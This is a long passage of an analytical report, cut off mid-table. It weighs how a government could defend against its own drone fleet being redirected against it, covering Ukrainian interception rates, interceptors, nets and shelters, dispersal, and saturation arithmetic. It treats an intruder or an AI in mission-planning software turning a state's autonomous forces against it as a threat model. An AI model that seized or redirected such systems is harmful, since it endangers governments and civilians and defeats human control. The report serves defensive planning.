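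Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones had fallen to 81% in December 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's "counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%*. The rate then rose while Russia was sending more drones. In May 2026, Russia launched 7,503, the most in any month up to then, and Ukraine stopped 91.5% of them, according to air force data in Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*. Welsch says the likely reasons are better coordination and the new interceptors. The improvement was probably real, because his count of places that drones struck fell.

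Russia was already shifting to jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). The overall interception rate fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July. Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which publishes Welsch's monitor, attributes the drop mainly to faster drones. On some days in August, two-thirds of the attacking drones were jet-powered.

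By September, Ukraine was stopping a much smaller share of the new jet drones than of older drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had intercepted about 55% of the 2,730 jets Russia launched that month (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). About 1,230 jets therefore got through, almost twice as many as the 634 drones of all kinds that got through in May, when Russia launched far more drones. The air force reported stopping 146 of 174 jets, or 84%, in a 12-hour attack on September 30, but that figure combines drones shot down with drones jammed (NV, 2026, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*).

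About a third of Russia's jet drones still got through in October (Euromaidan Press, *From laser to F-16 cannon*, 2026). At that rate, the 2,688 jets that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted as intercepted that month would mean Russia launched about 4,000 (*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*, 2026). In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down all but 255 of the jets (77%) and "neutralized" all but about 70 of the other drones (91%) (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026). On December 6, the new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the interception rate at 80% for jets and at least 95% for ordinary Shaheds.

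| Period | Drones counted | Share stopped | Wording of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | All long-range | 81% | Intercepted | Unmanned Airspace |
| May 2026 | All long-range | 91.5% | Intercepted | Welsch |
| July 2026 | All long-range | 86.8% | Intercepted | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| September 2026 | Jets | 55% | Intercepted | Fenbert, citing Zelensky |
| September 30, 2026 | Jets, one attack | 84% | Shot down or jammed | NV, citing the air force |
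| Late November 2026 | Jets, one week | 77% | Shot down | Vivdych, citing the General Staff |
| December 6, 2026 | Jets | 80% | "Neutralize" and shoot down | Fenbert, citing Drapatyi |

"Intercepted" may also include jamming, because the ministry lists electronic warfare among the means behind its totals.

Cheap interceptors were not the main reason for the recovery. Drapatyi said that F-16s shoot down 40% of the jet-powered drones. Aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap estimated that F-16s and MiG-29s together shoot down about 80%, in 24 Kanal's *F-16 і МіГ-29 збивають 80% реактивних "Шахедів"* (2026). Both estimates could be right only if MiGs and other crewed aircraft shot down as many of the drones as the F-16s did. Either way, Ukraine now relies heavily on a few crewed fighters. Drapatyi said these fighters were short of air-to-air missiles, and many F-16s were awaiting repairs in October,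 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses* (2026).

New interceptors have had some success. In one engagement, a unit destroyed five targets with five Bars interceptors. Around the start of October, makers told Kullab and Yurchuk that building enough of the new models and training pilots could take up to six months.

### What the record depended on

Ukraine reached 91.5% in conditions that a government facing its own drones would mostly lack. Its crews know that any Shahed crossing the front is hostile, so they can launch without checking whose it is. They have also chased the same few models thousands of times. A government would know its own drones at least as well. It could measure their speed and turning circle in advance and train its interceptors' cameras to recognize them, much as Yousuf and colleagues did with 3,494 pictures of their target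 quadcopter. But those cameras would also lock on to loyal drones of the same model, so crews would still need the order to land described earlier.

Ukrainian crews know roughly where drones will come from because they are defending a front line. Some units keep interceptors near it, ready to launch as soon as a radar detects something. Electronic warfare then steers many of the remaining drones into narrow corridors where other crews are waiting. A redirected fleet, by contrast, could take off from any base in the country, including one beside the capital.

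Loyal forces know where the state's large drone bases are, so they could station interceptors a few kilometers from each one and attack redirected drones as they climb away, when they are slow and close together. This would work better against a fleet kept at a dozen bases than against one whose drones are small enough to move by truck. The interceptor crews would need to belong to a different command from the base, or the attacker might control both.

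A propeller-driven Shahed takes more than an hour and a half to fly 300 kilometers over Ukrainian territory, so crews in the next sector can try if the first attempts fail. The redirected drone in the earlier example starts only 50 kilometers from its target and arrives in about 17 minutes. That is long enough for one or two 2.6-minute chases if the crews are already on duty and somebody quickly gives permission. Pilots also lose the landmarks they steer by over open water, especially in fog, so interceptors might protect a coastal capital less well than they protect Kyiv.

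Ukraine took years to adapt to Shaheds. Russia began using them in 2022, and Ukraine's interceptors reached a large scale only in the winter of 2025–26. Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* says that shortages of equipment, training time and radars had held the defenses back, as had a rigid hierarchy that delayed decisions. Most countries would have several of these problems on the first day of an attack. Even with all its experience, Ukraine needed about two months to raise its interception rate from 55% back to 77% after Russia switched to jet-powered drones, and a coup would probably succeed or fail in less time than that.

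Other countries can learn from Ukraine's experience, however. During the war in the Persian Gulf, Ukrainian interceptors and specialists helped defend American bases against Iranian drones. A government that trained with Ukrainian crews beforehand could avoid some of Ukraine's mistakes.

Finally, Ukraine's interceptors are made separately from the Russian drones they target, but a state's own attack drones and interceptors might share a manufacturer, an autopilot and a source of software updates. A single intrusion could then turn the attack drones against the government and ground the interceptors. Ukraine's industry is a useful model because it has more than 150 interceptor makers, and an intruder would have trouble compromising them all. Private companies in Ukraine have also formed their own air-defense groups, with 27 firms in a pilot program by May. Hrytseniuk said that "interceptors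 themselves do nothing," and these groups still work closely with the air force and depend on radar and communications.

### Aircraft that cheap interceptors can't catch

A defense built on cheap interceptors would probably be weakest against fast weapons. Just by adding a small jet engine to its drones, Russia cut Ukraine's interception rate from above 90% to 55%. Russia's jet drones fly at nearly 600 kilometers an hour, and Ukraine is preparing simulators for ones that fly at 900. A modern military already has much faster weapons. In May, Ukraine stopped 91.5% of drones but only 78% of cruise missiles and 26% of ballistic missiles, even though it used weapons far more expensive than a Sting against the missiles.

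Altitude causes a similar problem. The Sting can hit targets up to about 3 kilometers high. Large surveillance drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper can fly four times as high and fire missiles from there, so the Sting could not reach the drone or catch its missiles.

An attacker who controlled only part of a fleet would probably use its fast jets first, against radars and interceptor crews, and send the slow drones afterward. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that Russia's jets threaten the cheap layer that keeps Ukraine's missile defense affordable, but don't beat the missile defense itself. Loyal forces facing their own state's drones would likewise need missiles and fighters for the fast jets, and interceptors for the slow drones to avoid wasting missiles on them.

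Crewed fighters have one advantage over any drone in this role, because an intruder has to persuade the pilot and can't just change a file. This isn't a guarantee, since the rebels in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt found enough willing pilots.

The speed problem matters more for some fleets than for others, and most drones in a large fleet are likely to be small, cheap and slow. Ukraine reported neutralizing more than 43,000 small front-line drones in October 2026, by jamming as well as shooting. Interceptors and guns could shoot down drones like these if a fleet were redirected, but a few dozen jets or cruise missiles would mostly get past them.

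### Matching the numbers by building another fleet

The main advantage of interceptors is that a country can build enough of them to match the attackers. If 200 propeller-driven drones flew toward a capital, the defenders would need 840 interceptors to destroy that many, at February's rate of 4.2 flights for each drone destroyed. At $3,000 each, the interceptors would cost about $2.5 million, less than a single Patriot missile. Ukraine's factories could make them in half a day. No laser, missile or gun comes close on both price and coverage.

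The defenders would run short of pilots. If the attackers are within reach for 15 minutes and each attempt takes five, a pilot can make three attempts. The 840 flights would then require 280 pilots, all on duty and able to track what is in the same crowded airspace. With a 60% success rate, 111 would be enough. Welsch notes that up to 50 Russian drones sometimes arrive within 30 seconds, and at such a peak the defenders would need many more pilots than this average.

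Hrytseniuk says that Ukrainian pilots can fly interceptors from anywhere in the world, so a government could call on crews across the country. But the crews would need a working network. The Starlink cutoff aimed at Russia in February also disconnected some Ukrainian units, which then could not intercept drones.

Onboard guidance would remove the need for most of the pilots and much of the network. It would also give the country a second autonomous fleet, made up of thousands of armed drones that can launch within seconds and attack without human approval. The interceptors protecting parliament would be among the armed drones closest to it. A Sting has a range of 25 kilometers, so a launch site in the city center covers nearly 2,000 square kilometers. An attacker who redirected these interceptors could use them as weapons, and the city would lose their protection.

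Some interceptors can already be used for attack as well as defense. The Alexa Spatium, the first jet-powered model to enter Ukrainian service, can also attack helicopters and ground targets, according to the defense ministry. The Bars may be an adapted strike drone. This flexibility is valuable in a war because a unit can use the same aircraft for two jobs, but it is a serious flaw in a force meant to guard against redirection.

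A small interceptor would do less damage than most of the drones it is meant to stop, because its explosive charge only has to break a light airframe and its battery doesn't last long. It could kill people in the open, destroy a helicopter carrying ministers to safety or shoot down loyal drones, but it could not bring down a ministry building. So accepting a risk from small interceptors to reduce the risk from large attack drones might still be worthwhile.

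Designers could further reduce the second risk by leaving out the explosive and relying on ramming, or by fitting a mechanical switch that arms the charge only above a certain height. The switch would have to be mechanical because an attacker could rewrite any limit set in software, including the one that keeps the SCOUT interceptor beside its perimeter. Ramming, however, requires a more accurate hit, and a drone flying below the arming height would be safe from the charge. Keeping the batteries or warheads separate until a person fits them would stop most surprise attacks by the interceptors, but fitting them would take several of the 17 minutes in the earlier example.

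Gun turrets are easier to contain than interceptor drones. An attacker who took over an automated turret on a ministry roof could fire at people and helicopters within a kilometer or two, but could not send the turret across the city. Soldiers could cut its power or take away its ammunition. Turrets might therefore be safer than autonomous interceptors for defending the last kilometer around a few important buildings, although each one protects far less ground.

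## Nets, shelters and dispersal

A net or a concrete roof works even if nobody has decided that a friendly drone has become an attacker, whereas a turret or an interceptor drone is useful only after someone has. Militaries call such barriers passive protection, a term that also covers hiding potential targets and spreading them over many places.

### What each measure does

A net tangles a small quadcopter's propellers or sets off its warhead early. A cage on a vehicle works the same way, but the explosion is closer to the armor. Sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with rocks) stop fragments, and thick concrete can stop a large drone. Hardened aircraft shelters are concrete hangars with heavy doors. Soil protects buried command posts and cables, but the cables come above ground at telephone exchanges, which are easier to hit.

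Decoys draw some of the attack away from real targets. Smoke hides a building from a drone's camera, but it doesn't stop a drone flying to stored coordinates, and it weakens the defenders' lasers. Dispersal spreads out people, aircraft and supplies so that one hit destroys less.

In *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, recommends concrete enclosures, overhead nets, fishing line, decoys, tents to hide equipment, and layouts that keep crowds from queuing in the open. WaterISAC notes in *U.S. Department of War Publishes New Guidance for Physical Protection* (2026) that the advice also suits owners of civilian infrastructure.

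Some of the guide's advice assumes an attacker unlike a state's own redirected fleet. The guide says only that modest obstacles can deter cheap consumer drones. It also tells guards to look for the drone's operator, who is often 1 to 3 miles away. A redirected fleet could take its orders from a military headquarters or fly with no operator at all.

### No identification and no orders

A net over the entrance to parliament meets three of the five conditions almost automatically. It works without detecting a drone or determining whether the drone is loyal. It doesn't harm loyal drones, because they have no reason to fly into the doorway. An intruder can't switch it off or turn it against the people underneath, because the net has no software and receives no commands.

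Passive protection can also outlast the active defenses, because a concrete wall works without radar. Iran began its 2026 attacks on American bases by targeting the radars that detect missiles and drones, according to an Associated Press investigation in Ynetnews' *First the radars, then the rest* (2026). A redirected fleet could do the same, and would already have the radars' locations.

A bunker with networked locks, doors or ventilation has software that an intruder could attack. Hardened shelters at a drone base would also protect a redirected fleet from loyal forces' bombs. A state worried about redirection might therefore put its crewed fighters in the hardened shelters and keep its attack drones in ordinary sheds. If only a person can open the shed doors, the doors would also stop the drones from leaving on their own.

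Two conditions remain: the barrier must be strong enough, and it must survive the number of drones that hit it.

### Nets and concrete in Ukraine

Ukraine has installed anti-drone protection along more than 2,200 kilometers of frontline roads since April 2025, according to UNN's *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026), which cites the defense ministry. Mukhina's *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard* (2026) reports that a strategy running through 2028 makes road nets a national standard. Russia also uses nets, and its defense ministry claims 200 kilometers of protected corridors in the occupied part of the Kherson region, according to Zvezda's *Инженеры повесили более 200 км антидроновых сетей в Херсонской области* (2026).

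These lengths show that both armies think nets are worth the trouble, but not how many drones the nets stop. On December 1, 2026, photographs circulated of a Russian drone caught in a net over an apartment window in Kharkiv (NV, *Russian drone gets caught in protective netting outside Kharkiv apartment window*, 2026). It was a reconnaissance drone, so the incident didn't test what happens when a warhead explodes against a net. Axe (2026), in *Meet Russia's latest anti-drone armor*, describes Russian crews adding nylon nets to vehicles after cages and spines, and thinks the nets may gain a vehicle only a few minutes.

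Ukraine's electricity substations provide better evidence. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025) describes three levels of protection that the authorities defined in 2023. Level I is sandbags and gabions against shrapnel. Level II is a concrete structure that should withstand attack drones, built around each autotransformer, a large transformer that is hard to replace. Level III is a much bigger structure meant to survive a direct missile hit. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025) reports that Level I covered 90 facilities in 21 regions by September 2025.

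Level II protection has worked well against Shaheds. Serhii Sukhomlyn, who heads the state agency that built some of the structures, described a substation that Russia attacked with up to 20 Shaheds a day. On average, five or six hit it and damaged the outer net, but the concrete held, 112.ua reports. Energy minister Denys Shmyhal said some structures survived up to 20 hits, according to UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection*.

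Both men were defending an expensive government program. But a parliamentary commission that sharply criticized the program's prices knew of only one case in which a missile had broken through a Level II structure and destroyed the transformer. By October 2025, crews had moved 69 transformers into such structures and connected them to the grid, though Ukraine had since lost one of them. A success rate against missiles is hard to calculate because the commission's figures don't include the number of missiles that hit.

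Shmyhal also said that each structure costs less than one Patriot missile. That is roughly true of those built by the grid operator Ukrenergo, which paid up to 120 million hryvnias per transformer on average, or just under $3 million. Sukhomlyn's agency paid 200 to 500 million hryvnias, and the commission found that its prices were three to four times the market level. Recordings released by Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau appear to show insiders planning kickbacks of 10 to 15% on similar work at nuclear plants. Dishonest contractors can delay construction of these shelters, although the concrete itself can't be hacked.

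Protection against missiles costs far more. The agency's 22 Level III contracts came to 98 billion hryvnias, five times as much as its 22 Level II contracts, and by October 2025 it had completed no Level III structures. Ukrenergo has started putting substations underground instead. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* reported in February 2026 that one was finished and a second was under way, at tens of millions of dollars each. Burying all of Ukrenergo's nearly 100 key substations would cost about $3 billion, assuming $30 million each.

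A country doesn't have to protect everything. Former Ukrenergo head Volodymyr Kudrytskyi said that the 160 to 180 large transformers in government-held territory can carry two or three times what the country consumes. The roughly 70 under concrete in November 2025 could supply all or nearly all of the demand, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025). Power plants can't be protected this way. Sukhomlyn estimated that covering one large thermal plant would take about five years and a structure like the one over the Chornobyl reactor. Ukraine has kept many of its transformers but still suffered severe blackouts because Russia destroyed so much of the generating equipment.

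### Shelters for aircraft

Loyal forces would need their crewed fighters to survive the first hour, because cheap interceptors can't catch fast jets. Aircraft parked in the open are easy targets, as Ukraine's June 2025 drone strike on Russian bombers showed. On March 27, 2026, an Iranian missile destroyed an American E-3 radar plane worth up to $500 million on open ground in Saudi Arabia (Seck, *Calls for tougher US bunkers, hangars go back years, analysts say*).

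*Concrete Sky*, a January 2025 study by Walton and Shugart for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, counted aircraft shelters on satellite images. China has more than 3,000, enough for most of its combat aircraft. More than 650 are hardened and lie within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait. In the same area, excluding South Korea, the United States had added two hardened shelters since the early 2010s. The study calls it "foolish" to leave B-21 bombers, which cost over $600 million each, without shelters that cost about $30 million.

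General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force's chief of staff, argued against shelters in 2023, recalling that American 2,000-pound bombs had gone through the roofs of Iraq's shelters in the Gulf War. Seck reports Shugart's answer that a single missile scattering small bombs can destroy several aircraft in the open, but an attacker needs one missile for each shelter. Shugart estimates that the missile costs $20 million and a shelter $5 million, though that shelter is presumably smaller than a bomber needs.

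The price comparison means little when the attacker has stolen its missiles, but the number of missiles still matters. An attacker with 20 heavy missiles might destroy 60 or more closely parked aircraft, but at most 20 in separate shelters, and fewer if some missiles hit empty shelters.

*Netting To Shield F-35s At Tyndall AFB From Drone Attacks* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the US Air Force's tentative plans for nets at the Florida base and a heated, unsettled debate over hardening. Defense Secretary Hegseth, however, says the Pentagon is "hardening every installation on American soil" against sabotage and drones, according to *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases* (Turse, 2026). The military also dispersed aircraft and other equipment out of the Persian Gulf. A government under attack at home could move its aircraft abroad only if an ally agreed to take them.

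### What gets through

The weight and speed of a drone largely determine whether a barrier stops it. A 3-kilogram quadcopter at 25 meters a second carries about 900 joules of kinetic energy, which a well-anchored fishing net can absorb. A 200-kilogram Shahed at 185 kilometers an hour carries about 260,000 joules, nearly 300 times as much. A 1,300-kilogram cruise missile at 880 kilometers an hour carries almost 40 million joules, and the heavier weapons also carry larger warheads.

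| Barrier | What it usually stops | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Net or cage | A small quadcopter | A second drone through the hole, or any large drone |
| Sandbags and gabions | Fragments and debris | A direct hit |
| Concrete around a transformer | A Shahed, often many | A direct missile hit |
| Hardened aircraft shelter | Drones and small scattered bombs | A 2,000-pound bomb |
| Deep bunker | Most of the above | Attacks on its entrances, air supply and cables |

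Attackers also adapt. UNN's *Russia strikes the same targets with "Shaheds" up to 20 times* reports that Russia has struck the same energy sites 15 or even 20 times. Russia has also raised the Shahed's warhead from 40–50 kilograms to as much as 90. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the charge, so doubling the warhead increases that distance by only 26% (∛2 ≈ 1.26). A screen that had to stand 4 meters from the wall would now have to stand about 5 meters away. Builders can plan for the extra meter, but they can't easily move a screen once it is up.

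Based on the table, defenders have the advantage if the redirected fleet consists mainly of quadcopters and propeller-driven drones, but the attacker has it if the fleet includes bombers or cruise missiles. *US Air Operations Center in Qatar Was Severely Damaged by Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that a direct hit severely damaged the American center during the war with Iran. A government that ran its defense from one well-known building above ground would take the same risk.

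### Hiding from one's own planners

Decoys and dispersal depend on secrets, and a state's own military planners know many of them. DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* describes an American plan from the Carter years to move 200 nuclear missiles at random among 4,600 shelters. An enemy would have had to attack all 4,600 shelters, but only 200 if it knew which ones were full.

An AI in the mission-planning software, or a president who approved the evacuation plan, might have a list of the evacuation sites. Loyal officials could make that list useless by choosing new sites after the attack begins. They could draw lots to choose among many schools, hotels and warehouses, write the result on paper and leave their phones behind.

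Suppose the government divides into five groups, each able to govern alone, and sends them to five of 20 such buildings at random. An attacker that can destroy five buildings but has to guess which ones has about an 81% chance of hitting at least one group and a 1 in 15,504 chance of hitting all five. If everyone were in one of the 20 buildings, the attacker would have a 25% chance of killing them all. Dispersal therefore makes some losses more likely but total loss very unlikely. It fails if the groups reveal their locations, and the communication they need in order to govern can reveal them.

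### What a siege would require

Passive protection can't defeat an attacker. Its supporters say it gives defenders time, but the evidence is mixed. In an older scenario in Air & Space Forces Magazine, aircraft in hardened shelters survive a missile attack on an air base unharmed. But debris and more than 2,500 unexploded bomblets keep them on the ground, so the defenders can't use the time the shelters gained before cruise missiles target the aircraft later.

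Russian forces have hunted civilians with short-range drones in Kherson, in southern Ukraine, for more than two years. Residents have hung old European fishing nets over the streets, and crews on lift trucks mend the holes. *Popry wse: Die Drohnen-Fänger* (Hasselhoff, 2026) reports that about 64,000 people still live there, and that supermarkets, hospitals and gyms are open and buses are running. In much of the city, though, residents have had to move their lives indoors or into courtyards.

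That is impressive, but Kherson had about 280,000 people before the 2022 invasion, and most have left. The city also isn't surrounded. Ukraine's army holds the western bank of the Dnipro, and supplies arrive by road from the rest of the country. A redirected fleet could attack a capital from every side, and it could change its methods as Russia has. In June 2026, Radio Svoboda's *«Мене не злякаєш»* reported that residents described a new tactic of "burning out" the city.

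Defenders may benefit from waiting, depending partly on how the attacker keeps its drones flying. An attacker with 2,000 one-way drones that launches 100 a day runs out after 20 days. Quadcopters can keep returning as long as ground crews service them. An attacker with automated charging stations and a working factory could do without the crews and outlast people in shelters. The attacker can also send ground robots, which drive under road nets and can carry explosives to a bunker's door. Barricades and soldiers at the entrance could stop many of these robots.

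While the lawful government hides, a usurping leader can also use the delay to appear on television and persuade officials that the matter is settled. People in a bunker therefore need a way to broadcast as much as they need physical protection.

Even one day would let loyal forces bring in lasers and interceptors from distant bases, cut electricity and fuel to redirected bases, and phone the crews there to ask them to stop arming drones. With a week, allies could send fighters and missiles, and engineers could replace compromised software on some of the loyal drones.

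In the meantime, a city of 3 million would need 1,500 tonnes of dry food a day, at half a kilogram per person, or 75 trucks carrying 20 tonnes each. If households had two weeks of food at home, most of those trucks could stay off the roads, where their drivers would be in danger. People would also need water, and most city water systems need electricity to pump it.

A hospital running a 500-kilowatt diesel generator at full load burns about 3,200 liters a day, or around 45,000 liters in two weeks. Grid repairs need spare parts as well as concrete. Ukrenergo keeps two to three times the standard reserve of high-voltage equipment, according to Ukranews. Buried telephone lines with backup power at the exchanges would serve headquarters and hospitals, and battery radios would let everyone else hear government broadcasts.

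People could add some protection during the siege. Ukraine's military engineers covered 266 kilometers of road with nets in August 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ЗСУ з початку року захистили від дронів понад 1300 км логістичних шляхів* (2026). At that rate, almost 9 kilometers a day, a similar force could in theory cover a 10-kilometer route from a food depot to a hospital in little more than a day. The work would be slower under attack, and most countries have neither the crews nor the stockpile of nets. Concrete structures have to be built beforehand. Ukrenergo began building its Level II structures in the second half of 2023 and had covered only about half of its transformers by the end of 2025, partly because crews have to switch off a substation's equipment while they build around it.

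## Fleet size, starting position and warning time

Concrete shelters take years to build, so a government has to decide how many it needs long before an attack. That number depends partly on how many drones its own forces could send and how far away they would start. Announced fleet sizes can be misleading, because a country may build a million drones a year but have far fewer in stock, and fewer still that are armed, charged and within reach of a target.

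### How many drones there are

The Pentagon's main program for small attack drones, Drone Dominance, aims to buy more than 200,000 by 2027. It picks suppliers through trials called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the competing models. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the first trial led to orders for about 30,000 drones and that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 after the second.

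Deliveries are well behind orders. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that the program's own tracker listed 22,320 drones ordered after the first trial and 13,440 delivered by August 25, 2026. The order total is lower than Harper's figure. Only three of the eleven companies had delivered everything. Roblin thinks a parts shortage is the likely reason, since US law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese components that Ukraine and Russia rely on. Some of the delivered drones, including all 2,000 from one maker, were still awaiting inspection.

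It is unclear whether the Pentagon will get the money for a much larger force. For 2027, it requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had started in late 2025 with $225 million (Trimble, *Debrief*). All but $1 billion of the request depended on Congress passing a separate spending bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows that in early September the regular defense bills supported only the $1 billion. A bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would add $3 billion. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has suggested giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for drones if the separate bill fails (Freedberg, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, 2026).

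Even with full funding, less than a third of the money would go to buying drones and other unmanned vehicles. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), from the Department of War (the administration's other name for the Defense Department), sets aside $16.9 billion for this. At $35,000 each, roughly the price of a Shahed, that would buy about 480,000 drones, but some of the money would go to boats, submarines and ground robots.

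Ukraine and Russia each produce far more. Roblin writes that they now build "many millions" of small attack drones a year. They use up these drones quickly, so their stocks may be far smaller than their yearly production.

Russia's long-range drones show how hard it is to estimate a stockpile from production figures. In early 2026 the trade site DroneXL put Russian production at 404 Shaheds a day, with a goal of 1,000 a day by the end of the year. But Russia launched only about 166 long-range drones a day in December 2025, and about 40% of them were decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026), published by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. If both figures were right, Russia would have been adding about 7,000 drones a month to its stock. Anokhin suspects that production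 had stopped growing or that parts were scarce. Russia could still save up drones for a large raid, and it launched 653 on the night of December 5.

China publishes no comparable figures for its military. It makes most of the world's small civilian drones and many of the parts in Ukrainian and Russian drones, so it could probably build a fleet as large as either country's. It is unknown how much of that capacity the Chinese military has used to build armed drones.

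### Defenses at home

Much of the American counter-drone equipment is abroad. In 2026 the Pentagon delivered more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The $782 million cost also covered over 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 unmanned boats and submarines. That averages about $31,000 each, so most of the counter-drone systems are probably small items, such as single interceptors or handheld jammers, and few can be complete defenses with their own radar.

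There is no similar public total for the United States itself. The 2027 request includes $14.4 billion for counter-drone defenses, partly to extend protection to more than 250 sites, some of which may be abroad. That is at most $58 million per site, about the price of the nine lasers in the earlier example. But the regular bills left out the part of the request that contains this money. The Senate committee's bill has an additional $2 billion for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force and $500 million for passive defenses. The Department of Homeland Security is also investing heavily in drones and counter-drone equipment, as Collins (2026) reports in *How Much DHS Is Spending on Drones & Counter-Drone Tech*.

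### Layers and their limits

Militaries usually defend a place in layers, so that a second weapon can try to stop whatever gets past the first. If two independent layers each stop 80% of the drones that reach them, the share that leaks through is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 400 of 10,000. A third layer would reduce this to 80. The calculation fails if the layers have a common weakness. Suppose that one radar guides both layers and misses 5% of the drones. Those 500 drones get past both layers, along with 4% of the other 9,500, for a total of 880 leakers. Adding a third layer that used the same radar would still leave at least 500.

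The percentages also assume that each layer has time to engage every drone. Suppose that a site has ten gun turrets, each of which needs 8 seconds per target. If they have the same 40 seconds as the lasers described earlier, the site can engage 50 drones. If 200 drones arrive together, at least 150 get through, however accurate the guns are. In general,

leakers = *N* − *p* × min(*N*, *C*)

where *N* is the number of attackers, *p* the chance that an engagement succeeds and *C* the number of drones the site can engage in time. This is saturation. At 80% accuracy the site stops 40 of the 200 drones and 160 get through. Perfect accuracy would stop only ten more, whereas doubling the number of turrets would stop 40 more.

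A second layer with the same limit would also stop 40, leaving 120 leakers, whereas the simple percentage calculation gives eight. A defense that has performed very well against small raids can therefore still fail badly against a large one.

Better software for choosing which drones to shoot first may reduce the damage from an attack. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated 50 explosive drones attacking three zones defended by four weapons. The weapons needed time to turn and half a second to recharge, and Palmas considered full protection infeasible. A program that had learned by trial and error which drones to target consistently allowed less damage than one following fixed rules. It did so partly by weighing the value of the places under threat, which could help a government protect its most important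 sites. But the simulated drones followed fixed paths and did not react to the defense.

Poor sensing can also let attacking drones through. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) simulated a team of interceptor drones protecting a site. With perfect sensing, 0.1% of the attacking drones escaped the interceptors; with uncertain sensing, 14.4% did. Both results assume that the interceptors are faster than the attacking drones and receive secure instructions from a central computer. An attacker inside the military's networks might control that computer, and the attacker's fastest drones could outrun the interceptors.

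### Choosing where to attack

Suppose a country has 20 important sites, each with enough weapons to engage 50 drones, and every engagement succeeds. The country can engage 1,000 drones in total. If an attacker sends 20 drones to each site, it loses all 400. If it sends 200 to each of two sites, 300 get through, and the weapons at the other 18 sites go unused.

To stop 200 drones at any site the attacker might choose, the defenders would need to be able to engage 200 at each of the 20 sites, or 4,000 in total, which is ten times the number of drones the attacker has. The attacker has the advantage because it can decide where to concentrate its drones after the defenders have installed their weapons. A foreign enemy has to find out where the weapons are, but an attacker in the state's own planning system may already have a list of their locations.

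The Pentagon's 250 sites would have the same problem. If each could engage 50 drones, together they could engage 12,500, slightly fewer than the small drones the program had received by late August. An attacker could overwhelm a handful of sites with far fewer drones.

Defenders can reduce this advantage by using weapons that protect several sites at once, which short-range guns and lasers can't do. Suppose ten of the 20 sites are in the capital and are defended by interceptor drones instead of guns. With a range of 25 kilometers, the interceptors could all fly to whichever site was under attack and engage 500 drones there, more than the attacker's whole force.

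The attacker also has to get its drones to the target at the same time. If the 200 drones arrive in four groups of 50, several minutes apart, the defenders can finish with one group and reload before the next. Drones from different bases can arrive together without communicating if the attacker calculates their takeoff times in advance, but wind and delays on the ground will spread them out. A simultaneous attack might also be hard to launch from one base if crews have only a few launch rails.

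### What Russia's raids show

Russia has been trying to saturate Ukraine's defenses for years. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* describes how Russia increased its launches from an average of about 130 a week before September 2024 to a peak of about 1,100 within six months. Hits grew roughly in proportion, to about 110 a week, nearly ten times the previous year's average. If Ukraine could have stopped only a fixed number of drones, nearly all the additional ones would have hit, so it must have expanded its defenses or had spare capacity.

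CSIS uses "saturation" to mean gradual attrition through constant attacks, which is slower than overwhelming one site in 40 seconds. Russia has often lost more than 75% of its Shaheds, but it accepts these losses because the attacks wear down civilians and use up Ukraine's scarce air-defense missiles. A coup would probably be over before this attrition had much effect, unless the loyal forces started with few missiles.

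Anokhin's monthly figures only weakly support the idea that more launches make each drone more effective. The share of launches that ended in a hit rose from about 3% in January and February 2025 to 17% in December, while the number of launches grew. But in July, when Russia launched the most drones (6,297), only 11.5% hit, the lowest share since March. In April it launched only 2,422, and almost 16% hit. In May 2026, Ukraine's interception rate was high even though Russia launched a record number of drones.

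Individual raids are more surprising. In December 2025 Russia launched four very large attacks that combined drones with missiles. The last row of the table shows Anokhin's totals for the month without those four raids.

| Night in December 2025 | Drones launched | Of which strike drones | Hits | Hits per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 653 | 300 | 60 | 9.2% |
| 12–13 | 465 | 270 | 48 | 10.3% |
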